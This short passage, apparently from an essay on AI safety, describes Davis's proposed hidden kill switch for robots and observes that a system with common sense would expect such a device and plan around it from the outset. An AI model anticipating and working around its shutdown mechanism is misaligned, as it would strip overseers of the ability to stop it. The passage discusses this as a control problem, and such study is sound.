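Davis also suggested a simple safeguard, a device inside a robot that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. He thought developers could keep the details from the machine. A system with little understanding of people would probably never suspect that the device existed, but one with ordinary common sense would expect its builders to have some way of switching it off and could take that into account from the start.
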